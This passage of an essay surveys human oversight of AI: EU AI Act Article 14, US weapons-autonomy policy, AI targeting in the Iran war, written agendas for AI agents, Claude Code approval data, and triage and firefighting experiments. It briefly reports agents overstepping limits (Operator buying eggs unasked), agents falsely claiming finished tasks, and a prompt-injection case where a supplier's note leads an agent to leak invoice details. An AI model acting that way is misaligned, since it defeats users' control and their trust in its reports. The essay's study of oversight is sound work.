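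The crumple zone can also hide Matthias's responsibility gap. If the public and the courts readily blame whoever was at the controls, someone will appear to be at fault and the gap may go unnoticed. An organisation that wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to keep a person in the loop, whether or not that person can do anything useful.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) is the best-known attempt to make human oversight a legal duty. It applies to high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring and emergency triage. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's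 autonomy and the setting. Providers can build these measures into the product, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or both.

The article then lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What designers and employers still have to decide |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | How much understanding is enough, and which warning signs to display |
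| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | How to counteract the tendency |
| Interpret its output correctly | What explanations to provide, and how to test whether overseers understand them |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | How much time an overseer needs, and how many cases one person may handle |
| Intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure | What counts as a safe state, and who takes over the work |

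Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control. Two reviewers who see the same screen may make the same mistake, so the safeguard depends largely on how independently they check the match.

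The list covers most of the reasons why supervisors fail. Its first and third items deal with information, and the second names automation bias. Article 26 covers authority by requiring organisations to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But the doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still scored worse with bad advice, which suggests that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. The article also sets no figure for time, workload or the share of errors that overseers should catch. A hospital could give its nurses a manual, a warning about over-reliance and an override button without knowing whether they could correct the triage aid in a busy hour, which the planted-error test would show.

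None of this binds providers of high-risk systems yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed their duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Developers therefore have more time to run such tests before they must comply.

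Other governments have so far stated only general principles. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced the appeal and plans to seek an international agreement on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Article 36's 2013 objection that a promise of control means little until governments say how much control they want and who should have it also applies here.

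### Human judgement over the use of force

The AI Act does not cover military systems. In the United States, the main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule is that a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive requires human "judgment", whereas campaigners wanted "control". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that this means human involvement in the broader decision about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A weapon that selects its own targets after launch and cannot be recalled could therefore comply if a commander had used good judgement beforehand. An American white paper from 2018 defended the directive's word "appropriate" as flexible, because the right level of judgement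 varies between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon. The directive is firmer about preparation. Operators need training and an interface they can readily understand, developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons both before development and before deployment. The deputy defence secretary can waive that review in an urgent military need.

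Ekelhof thought that "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "meaningful human control" required much the same in practice. The two phrases may at least be similarly vague. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the first, which is the American phrase, has never had a clear definition. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make it more specific in its draft of the annual defence bill. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end its operation and switch to manual control if it failed. The system would also have to give them adequate monitoring data and record how it selected targets. These requirements are closer to Article 14, and the records would provide part of the backward link that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want. The committee also assigned the testing to a Pentagon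 office whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

The 2023 text of the directive may already be out of date. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the defence secretary to update it within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The same analysis considers treating the entire "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would matter for software that only recommends targets and leaves the firing to people, because a definition limited to what happens after someone activates a weapon doesn't cover it.

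### Approval at high speed in the Iran war

Such software was prominent in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, as Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

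Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir disputes the last point and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model, Claude, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the software, the data, the people or some combination failed.

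The pace alone does not show whether people had control, because several people can work at once and staff may have examined some targets weeks in advance. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but if each needed 20 minutes of one reviewer's attention, 14 reviewers working around the clock could have covered them all. To judge the quality of the approvals, an investigator would need to know how many people reviewed the targets, what information they saw, how old it was and how often they rejected a target.

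Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough, because AI shortens the time in which anyone could intervene. The retired general David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. This distinction is less clear in practice than on paper, because a reviewer who approves every recommendation within seconds has let the software decide, even if the decision is formally the reviewer's.

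More time at the final step might not have saved the school if outdated intelligence was to blame. In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Kwik (2022) surveyed nearly a decade of proposals for controlling autonomous weapons and arranged their common elements in the order commanders use them. Commanders first need to understand the weapon and its surroundings. They can then choose and configure it, limit where and when it operates, and predict its effects. Others can fairly hold them accountable only after these steps. A mistake near the start carries through to the end. For example, if a database entry is out of date, an officer who checks a recommended target against it will still find that the two agree.

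### Certifying the machine instead

Cummings concludes from such failures that people under time pressure, with too much data and lives at stake, cannot exercise meaningful control, so demanding it offers false comfort. Cummings would replace the demand with *meaningful human certification* at two layers. At the strategic layer, a senior person decides in advance that a target is legitimate and under what conditions forces may attack it. At the design layer, the manufacturer and the military must prove through rigorous tests that the weapon identifies targets and respects the rules of engagement better than people would in similar circumstances.

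Cummings thinks some existing weapons would pass. A Tomahawk cruise missile can hit a fixed, well-mapped building from more than 1,000 miles away, more accurately than a tired and frightened pilot. In 2019, Cummings judged that machines were nowhere near good enough for use against moving or unexpected targets, because image-recognition software failed on something as simple as a school bus lying on its side. Cummings thinks there would be a duty to use later systems if they could be shown to do better than people.

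Research outside warfare lends this argument some weight. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when the person was better than the AI and to worsen it when the AI was better. Adding a human supervisor to a machine that outperforms them may therefore reduce accuracy, as in the example of the reviewer and the 1,000 decisions.

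Accuracy was only one of the reasons for wanting human control. A weapon could make fewer mistakes than soldiers overall and still fail to respond to a reason for holding fire that any soldier would recognise, such as an attempt to surrender that looks unlike the ones in its test data. Cummings does address responsibility. Manufacturers of American weapons are largely protected from liability for battlefield accidents, and Cummings wants to end that protection. The strategic layer, where people choose the targets, is more troubling. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because faulty maps and a poor review had led planners to mistake it for a supply warehouse. Cummings replies that the line of accountability in such cases is clear, yet the public still has no official account of what happened at Minab.

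Calvert considers certification compatible with meaningful human control. The person who certifies a system knows it and is responsible for it, and so belongs in the chain that the tracing condition requires. Certifiers are distant from the action, but the Delft theory already counts lawmakers and designers, who are distant too. The certified machine must still respond to human reasons. On this view, Cummings was attacking an early, narrow version of meaningful human control, in which one operator had to steer or approve everything. Calvert grants that certification makes legal responsibility clearer.

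The reply works as a point about the theory. But if a signature given years earlier can count as control, a government could claim that a weapon nobody can stop is under human control, which is what the campaigners set out to prevent. Calvert requires tracking as well as a certifier, but does not say how much distant control can make up for having no one close by. A certifier can judge how a weapon performs in general, but noticing that a particular building has become a school requires someone with current information.

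Both also leave open how good a system must be and how to find out. Cummings admitted that engineers did not know how to test learning systems for mistakes they might make in unfamiliar conditions, and Calvert lists the same problem as unsolved. Certification also did not cover how the software and three startled pilots on Flight 447 would act together. Elish observes that the autopilot met its certification standard because the standard required only that the pilots receive a specified time to take over.

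## Setting limits before an AI agent acts

A certifier decides in advance what a machine may do in general. Someone who uses an AI agent can also set limits in advance, such as which messages it may answer, how much it may spend and when it must ask her first. Ordinary consumers now face these decisions. OpenAI's Dots are agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they previously required a $100 subscription and compete with Meta's Muse and an assistant from the startup Instinct.

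### Why approving every step fails

Baum and colleagues describe a "secretary agent" that handles email for the leader of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings, declines unimportant requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It deals with dozens of items an hour, so if she had to approve every action, she would still be doing much of the work she wanted to hand over.

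Her approvals would also be unreliable unless she took her time. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each from an AI agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt, which briefly described the next action, approved 55 per cent of these unsafe requests. Others saw the user's original instructions, a record of what the agent had done and a plain statement of the combined effect, and approved 24 per cent. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the fuller one. At 33 seconds each, 40 approvals an hour would take her 22 minutes.

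Users can't detect some kinds of harm from a permission prompt about a single step. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice details into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the user wants the auditor to receive a file and this one has an ordinary name.

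Checking the agent's work once a week has the opposite weakness, because it can reveal a problem too late to undo it. Suppose the secretary agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to six researchers. Each asked for it and had a good reason to read it, but in sending all six copies the agent spread confidential work far more widely than the group leader would have allowed. When she finds out at the weekly check, she cannot get the copies back. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of such failures, notes that users may regain control only after an agent has begun or finished something consequential.

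### What the agenda contains

Baum and colleagues propose that the person write a *normative agenda* before the agent starts work. The agenda sets out the rules and values the agent must respect and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. The agent acts within the agenda, and the person later inspects the record and revises the agenda. They call this anticipatory oversight. It doesn't replace live intervention, because the agent must still stop and ask when those conditions are met.

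An agenda has four kinds of content. The sample entries below are invented for the secretary agent.

| Content | What it settles | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and what comes first | Keep my correspondence moving. Give collaborators priority. |
| Authorisation boundaries | What the agent may and may not do | You may decline meetings and unsolicited requests from journalists. Do not send unpublished work outside the project. |
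| Considerations | Values and commitments to weigh when the rules do not settle a case | I am responsible for my students' progress. People trust this group to be discreet. |
| Escalation triggers | When the agent must hand a decision back | Ask me when two entries conflict, or when you cannot tell in what capacity someone is writing. |

Most entries are defaults with exceptions. For example, the agent may turn journalists away, but not one who is also a long-standing collaborator. Nobody can list every exception beforehand, so the agent also needs to know the reasons behind the rules. Many of those reasons come from the person's roles. The group leader's university already has a confidentiality policy, and she has duties towards the students she supervises. Relying on these existing policies and duties saves her work, but it leaves gaps because people rarely write down what they take for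 granted.

An agenda also needs a mechanism that makes the agent follow it, and Baum and colleagues list three kinds. Developers can train the agent to respond to the reasons in the agenda, build limits into its software, or add outside controls, such as a monitor that can halt it.

### One week with the secretary agent

On Monday the group leader writes the agenda above and tries it on old messages in a test account. The agent would have declined a meeting with her dean, so she adds an exception.

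On Tuesday afternoon, a science journalist who once co-wrote a paper with the group leader asks for the group's new, unpublished manuscript. His deadline is the next morning. The agenda lets the agent decline requests from journalists, but it also gives priority to collaborators. Because these entries conflict, the agent sends him nothing, forwards his message to the group leader with a note about the conflict, and carries on with the other mail. She phones the journalist and explains the findings without giving him the manuscript.

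On Friday she reads the week's record, which the software has grouped by type of sender. The agent declined 20 meetings, 13 of them with students. Each refusal had a good reason, usually that the time was already taken, since students tend to ask at short notice. But she would not have chosen this pattern. Her agenda mentioned her students' progress but gave the agent no way to protect it when her calendar was full.

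She therefore reserves four half-hour slots a week for students and tells the agent to alert her once it has refused two students. She also offers the 13 students new times and explains how the agent handles their requests, so that they can object if the new rules don't work either. The following Friday she checks whether the pattern has changed. Baum and colleagues call this cycle a spiral, because each round should leave the agenda clearer and better tested. Some revisions happen within a day, while others wait for a larger change, such as a new job.

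### Reasons beyond the single message

The agent based every refusal that week on a proximal reason, usually the lack of a free slot, and missed a distal one, the group leader's commitment to teaching. Baum and colleagues see the agenda as a way to apply the tracking condition to distal reasons, which a person has to supply before the agent acts. The agent tracks the agenda only if its behaviour changes when the agenda does. A tester can check this by changing one entry, replaying the same messages and seeing whether the right decisions change.

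Baum and colleagues also use the agenda to answer Veluwenkamp, who argued that tracking cannot identify who is responsible if the reasons apply to everyone. They reply that the reasons in an agenda belong to the person whose roles put them there. Perhaps everyone has some reason to want students taught well, but the group leader has a particular duty to teach hers. The reply works, but her role seems to identify her and the tracking adds little, which is close to Veluwenkamp's own view.

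Baum and colleagues take their account of the supervisor's job from Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people supervise automated machines. Sheridan divided the job into five functions: planning the task, teaching it to the computer, monitoring the work, intervening when necessary and learning from the result. Monitoring suffers most as automation increases, partly because attention fades, so the supervisor has to shift effort to planning and teaching beforehand and to learning afterwards. The group leader planned and taught on Monday, intervened on Tuesday and learned on Friday. She did almost no monitoring, which makes the escalation triggers critical, because probably nobody is watching if one fails.

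Managers delegate to people in a similar way, by setting goals and reviewing results. But a new human secretary picks up unwritten expectations from colleagues and can explain, when asked, why a task matters. Baum and colleagues do not think anyone can rely on an AI agent to do the same, so the person delegating has to write down much of what would normally go unsaid.

### Four ways the agenda can fail

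A *specification failure* occurs when the agenda is incomplete or unsuitable. For example, the group leader would be at fault if she had said nothing about unpublished work even though her role plainly required her to protect it.

In a *translation failure*, the software does not turn the agenda into something the agent can act on, and the provider is responsible. OpenAI's workspace agents show how this might happen. The person building an agent describes a restriction in plain words, and the software drafts a rule for that person to review, such as one that limits email to recipients at one company. But a rule that stops the agent from searching for the word "confidential" doesn't stop a different search from returning a message that contains it. Someone who wanted to keep the agent away from confidential mail would have a much narrower rule than they intended. OpenAI warns of this in its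 instructions, so the provider may not be as clearly responsible as the scheme suggests.

In a *compliance failure*, the agent has a suitable rule and breaks it. OpenAI's earlier agent, Operator, was supposed to ask before any purchase. In February 2025, the NZ Herald published a journalist's account of Operator buying eggs without asking. OpenAI acknowledged that the agent had fallen short of its safeguards. The provider is responsible for this kind of failure too.

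An *inspection failure* occurs when nobody properly compares the record with the agenda. The group leader is at fault if she skips her Friday review, but the provider is at fault if its software gives her a million entries that no human could read.

### Answering for harm without being at fault

Harm can occur without any of these failures. Suppose a confidential draft leaks through an exchange that nobody could have foreseen. Matthias would find a responsibility gap here. Baum and colleagues think the group leader must still answer for the leak, under a principle they call *strict moral answerability*. People with a stake, such as the co-author whose work leaked, may demand an explanation, and the leader owes them one. "Strict" comes from criminal law, where a strict offence requires no intention, recklessness or negligence.

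The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for something only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Nobody has that opportunity with an unforeseeable leak. Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. The group leader could not have prevented this leak at the moment it happened, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against leaks in general. Writing the agenda was one of those precautions.

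Someone who must answer for a harm does not necessarily deserve blame for it. The group leader may justify what happened, for instance by showing that urgent deadlines had to come before some student meetings. Or she may offer an excuse, admitting that the agenda was wrong but showing that she could not reasonably have known. Blame is appropriate only if she can do neither. The students have a right to an explanation even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent reached its decisions. The provider may also be fully answerable for the same harm, since one party's responsibility does not reduce the other's.

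The proposal closes only one of the gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguished, the gap in moral accountability. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that it does not settle who should compensate the victim. It could also place users in Elish's moral crumple zone, because angry customers and newspapers may treat an explanation as an admission of guilt, even though the theory separates the two. The proposal works best for one person in a recognised role. Baum and colleagues do not extend it to several people who share an agent, such as the parents who let one order the family's groceries.

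### Luck and the appearance of control

Moral luck is the problem that people's moral standing can seem to depend on things outside their control. Two group leaders may write their agendas with equal care, yet only one agenda may cover the week's awkward cases. Baum and colleagues accept that luck remains under their proposal, though the result depends less on whether the agent happens to act well and more on whether the agenda happens to anticipate the right problems. A critic could say that this turns bad luck into fault, because any harm now looks like a gap in the agenda. Baum and colleagues reply that both leaders are answerable whatever happens, but that the unlucky one has an excuse if nobody could have expected her to foresee the problem. That is fair as long as people judge her agenda by what she knew when she wrote it, which is hard to do after the harm has occurred.

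An agenda and a file of inspection reports could also create an illusion of control if an organisation produced them for a regulator while its agent carried on as before. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre" and concede that their proposal cannot prevent it, but argue that it makes the pretence easier to recognise. A real agenda contains reasons as well as rules, a real inspection covers patterns across many actions, and the person remains answerable even if the paperwork is in order. The replay test would also help, because it would show whether changing the agenda changes what the agent does.

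Baum and colleagues cite researchers who attacked working agents and found eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported finishing tasks they had not finished. A false report like that would make the Friday review ineffective. Baum and colleagues conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until agents can reliably follow an agenda and people can inspect and revise it.

### Granting autonomy according to risk

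Liu and Xu propose a rule that is simpler to apply, in which an AI system decides less by itself as the risk rises. They class data entry and basic customer support as low-risk, and shopping recommendations and content moderation as moderate-risk. Some products already offer a rough version of this rule. ChatGPT, for example, has settings such as "Always ask" and "Allow read actions"; the second lets it read an app's information without asking.

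Such a setting takes seconds to choose and needs no weekly review. It suits tasks where a single action could be dangerous, such as a large payment. It would not have helped the students, because declining each meeting is low-risk on its own. It could also miss the invoice leak, in which the agent sent an ordinary file to the right person. The two approaches can be combined by making high risk one of the agenda's escalation triggers.

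An agent that asks people only about actions they cannot undo may still interrupt them often, depending on its job. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models, and estimated that 0.8 per cent were irreversible. But almost half the actions were in software engineering, where people can often reverse a change. A secretary agent would probably have a higher share, because it sends emails all day and the paper's example of an irreversible action was sending an email to a customer.

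### How people supervise agents in practice

The most detailed usage figures come from Anthropic's own February 2026 study of Claude Code, its agent for programmers. In the study, people who had used the agent fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had used it 750 times did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

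Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That is plausible, but people who approve every step have less need to interrupt, and the number of interruptions does not measure how many mistakes users missed. Many interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. In 32 per cent of them users were supplying technical information or corrections, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, describes a more serious misunderstanding. A user asked for a change to a README file, which introduces a software project, but the agent started running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

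Claude Code also stops itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This resembles escalation, except that the agent decides when it is uncertain enough to ask.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that step-by-step approval is a weak safeguard. Users approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably safe, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than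 usual because they were not working on their own projects, but the gap is very large. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for most individual subscribers and small teams, and in October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

For single dangerous commands, the more convenient arrangement also seems safer. But the check mainly screens for actions that are destructive, irreversible or outside the user's systems. It would not detect that a secretary agent was neglecting students, because each refusal is harmless by that standard and the check has no information about what the group leader cares about.

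People pay much more attention to plans than to individual steps. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it showed them, compared with 3 per cent of permission requests. Some of the plan rejections were probably just requests for changes, but the difference suggests that people exercise judgement when a decision is large enough to be worth thinking about. This supports Baum and colleagues' proposal to move human effort to the start of a task, although a plan for one programming job is much simpler than an agenda for a whole working life.

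The limits people already set in advance are less encouraging. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking for approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A group leader tired of escalations could make her agenda just as permissive by adding one line telling the agent to use its own judgement.

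## Experiments on control in medical triage and firefighting

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch institute for applied research, and at Delft University of Technology have used simulated emergencies to compare several ways of dividing decisions between a person and a machine, such as an agenda written in advance or a request for approval at every step. Participants had to make moral decisions quickly, and the researchers recorded what they did and asked how much control they felt.

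### Three ways to divide the decisions

A *team design pattern* is a reusable description of how people and a machine work together. It sets out who does which task, who may overrule whom and what they tell each other. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) presents each pattern as a diagram of people and machines lifting blocks that stand for tasks. Red blocks stand for moral decisions. A machine drawn with a full heart has a model of human values good enough to make such decisions, while one drawn with half a heart can only recognise them. Each diagram comes with a list of requirements, advantages and disadvantages.

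Van der Waa and colleagues compared three patterns, which have shorter names here than in the original.

| Pattern | Who decides | Expected drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The software recommends, and the person makes every decision | The advice may sway people without their noticing, and their workload does not fall |
| Divided cases | The software keeps routine cases and passes on the morally difficult ones, and the person can change the division | Checking the division takes time |
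| Prior instruction | The person states their values beforehand, and the software then decides every case while the person watches | The software works too fast for anyone to follow every decision |

### Seven health professionals

In November 2020, van der Waa and colleagues tested the patterns with seven health professionals in the Netherlands. Four had done triage as volunteers, for instance with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. Each played the doctor in a simulated emergency department during a pandemic and had to send each of 16 patients to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds to follow the guidelines every time, and patients grew sicker while they waited. Participants did one round alone, then one with each pattern, always in the same order. They thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards, using their questionnaire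 answers as prompts.

For divided cases and prior instruction, the software used each participant's answers about whether age, profession, gender and family situation should affect a patient's priority. Severe symptoms scored 3 points, average symptoms 2 and mild symptoms 1. Each preference added or subtracted a quarter of a point, depending on whether the patient matched it, and a total of 2.5 earned a bed in intensive care. A few quick answers could therefore outweigh the severity of a patient's symptoms. If a participant had stated a preference on all four characteristics, a patient with average symptoms who matched three would score 2.5 and go to intensive care, while a patient with severe symptoms who matched none would score 2 and go to the ward.

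Five of the seven participants ranked the advice pattern first, mainly because they made every decision themselves. The participants felt most in control under this pattern, yet many changed their minds when the software disagreed with them. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best", but the advice came from ten people who were not medical experts.

When the software divided patients between itself and the participants, all participants valued being able to overrule the division. But most found it hard to keep an overview, because the software's decisions limited their own. For example, if the software filled the last intensive care bed, they could no longer assign a patient to it. Two participants trusted the software with its share and concentrated on their own patients.

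Six participants ranked prior instruction last, and the seventh liked it only if a person could overrule the software. None felt that stating their values beforehand had given them control, even when they thought the software was following those values. They also felt less responsible for the patients. Baum and colleagues' normative agenda may have the same problem, although people revise an agenda over time, whereas these participants answered a short questionnaire once.

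Seven interviews are too few to show how common such reactions are, and because the order of the rounds was fixed, practice or fatigue may have affected the later ones. The professionals found the task fairly realistic, rating it about 76 out of 100.

### Three components that did not agree

Van der Waa and colleagues proposed measuring control in three ways but examined only one, the control people felt. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) used all three measures with a revised version of the triage task. Their 21 participants had no medical background and were 27 years old on average. The experiment took place in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared they would soon have to ration care. Participants had three intensive care beds and six ward beds for 16 patients. They first worked alone and then used the three patterns in random order.

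| Component | How the researchers scored it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective control: the person feels in control | Ratings of overview, time pressure and the quality of decisions, plus satisfaction with four decisions shown again afterwards | No measurable difference between patterns |
| Normative control: the team follows the guidelines | Share of decisions that an experienced ambulance nurse had judged acceptable | 54 per cent overall, highest with divided cases, then advice; prior instruction did not differ measurably from working alone |
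| Moral control: the team follows the person's own values | Plus one, zero or minus one for each decision, depending on how it treated patients the person wanted to favour | Close to zero in every round |

Participants' ratings suggest that the patterns gave them equal control, but the guideline scores suggest otherwise. Van den Bosch and colleagues conclude from the guideline scores that people could exercise more control with advice and divided cases.

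The ratings may be unreliable for two reasons. Participants reported a good overview and little time pressure, yet many told the experimenter that the task was difficult, and some worried whether they had done the right thing. Participants also rated whether their decisions had distributed care well, but they could agree after watching the software do all the work.

The guideline scores have a different weakness, because the nurse judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were left. A participant who kept an intensive care bed free for someone sicker might save more lives but would lose a point. Van den Bosch and colleagues believe that many participants planned ahead like this, though they cannot confirm this from their data. They also consider compliance a weak measure of control, since a team can follow the guidelines without the person having any influence.

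The moral measure failed. Van den Bosch and colleagues blame the questionnaire, which asked people outright whether, say, married parents should have priority and gave them little reason to reflect. The scoring may also be at fault, because if a participant favoured married patients, sending one home counted against the participant's values even if that patient was barely ill. Scores were near zero even under prior instruction, when the software's formula included the participant's stated priorities. For a participant who favoured older people, women, married people and care workers, the software would send a single 28-year-old male librarian home and give a married 62-year-old nurse a ward bed, although their symptoms and fitness were the same. The measure did not detect even this strong influence, so it is poor evidence of whether people had moral control.

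Participants felt less moral strain under prior instruction, but they liked it least and found it the least believable. It may still be the only option when events move too fast for a person or the connection to the machine fails. Van den Bosch and colleagues cite a 2024 chapter on military teams, in which van Diggelen and others propose that people define beforehand when and how a machine may act. Their proposal offers no evidence that people would keep control, and the two triage studies give some reason to doubt that they would.

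### How experts would measure control over a robot

The fire brigade in Rotterdam uses remote-controlled robots in buildings that are too dangerous for people. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, consider a more independent robot that would make routine decisions and pass moral ones to its operator. To find out how to measure the operator's control, they held a 90-minute online discussion with five researchers from engineering, law, human factors and computer science, and put six deliberately provocative statements to them.

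Some of the statements concerned what the operator does when the robot keeps a decision for itself. If the decision is morally sensitive, taking it over is a hit and leaving it with the robot is a miss. Taking over a harmless decision is a false alarm. This gives two rates:

- **hit rate** = hits ÷ (hits + misses)
- **true discovery rate** = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

If the robot wrongly keeps ten sensitive decisions and the operator takes over six of them, along with twelve harmless ones, her hit rate is 60 per cent. Her true discovery rate, the share of her interventions that were necessary, is only a third. Two of the experts argued that the hit rate matters for control and the true discovery rate does not. That seems right in principle, although an operator who is busy with twelve harmless decisions is more likely to miss the next serious one.

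The experts wanted to know why an operator had missed something, because an overloaded operator needs a robot that demands less attention, while an inexperienced one may need training. The experts accepted good outcomes only as indirect evidence of control, since a person who is fully in control can still make a bad decision.

They also rejected the idea of a pass mark. They see control as a matter of degree and think designers should aim for the highest score they can reach. This is awkward for a specification such as the triage aid's requirement sheet, because a tester must be able to mark a requirement as unmet. A hospital could still set a minimum for one measure, such as the share of planted errors that nurses catch, without claiming that control begins at that figure.

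The discussion produced suggestions rather than test results. Four of the five experts had published on how to measure control, so some may have been judging methods close to their own.

### A more and a less autonomous robot

The same three researchers then ran an experiment with 72 people recruited from their university and personal contacts, most of them aged 25 to 34 (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025, *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*). Each participant supervised two simulated robots, one after the other, as they searched a burning office building for up to 15 minutes. Decisions included whether to put out a fire before moving an injured person and whether to send in firefighters.

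Both robots predicted how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6. The less autonomous robot passed a decision to the participant if the prediction was above 3.5, and the more autonomous one only if it was above 5. Participants could always take a decision over or hand it back. The researchers had derived the predictions from the ratings of 54 people. For sending a firefighter to rescue a victim, the formula was:

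**sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes − 1.91 × cool − 0.48 × near**

Here "minutes" is how long the building can burn before it collapses. "Cool" is 1 if the temperature is below the safety limit, and "near" is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire. Each is otherwise 0. With 40 minutes left, a high temperature and a distant fire, the result is 4.47. The less autonomous robot would ask the participant what to do, while the more autonomous one would decide by itself.

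The 54 people had also said how comfortable they would be with a machine making each decision. On average, they went from comfortable to uncomfortable at a sensitivity of 4.2, and Verhagen and colleagues took this as the threshold above which a person should decide. By that standard, a participant should have taken over the rescue decision from the more autonomous robot.

The control score had five parts:

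- how well participants felt they could manage the task, including the time pressure;
- what they knew about the situation, tested by questions during pauses;
- how well they understood the robot, tested in the same way;
- whether they took over the right decisions and left the others alone;
- how morally responsible they held themselves and the robot.

The researchers rescaled each part to run from 0 to 1 and used the lowest as the final score, a method adapted from work on automated driving. Someone with 0.9 on four parts and 0.4 on the fifth would score 0.4, because knowing the building well does not make up for failing to intervene.

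Participants averaged 51 per cent with the less autonomous robot and 47 per cent with the more autonomous one. They also had more moral trust in the less autonomous robot, rating it more ethical and sincere (5.81 compared with 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 7). They said they agreed more with how it divided the decisions, and they changed its division less often. Their trust in the robots' competence did not differ measurably.

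The difference in control is small, and the scoring may account for part of it. The less autonomous robot never kept a decision above 3.5 for itself, so a participant who changed nothing got full marks for intervening correctly. With the more autonomous robot, changing nothing counted as repeatedly failing to intervene, and participants took over only 27 per cent of the decisions they should have. Protecting people from their own inattention is valuable, but it does not show that they exercised more control.

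The evidence that people prefer to be more involved is weaker than Verhagen and colleagues' conclusion suggests, because only 38 of the 72 participants noticed how the robots differed, even though one passed 71 per cent of decisions to the participant and the other 19 per cent. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and 5 had no preference. It is troubling that so many missed the difference, because a product update could move most of the moral decisions from people to the machine without many users realising it.

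### What the explanations changed

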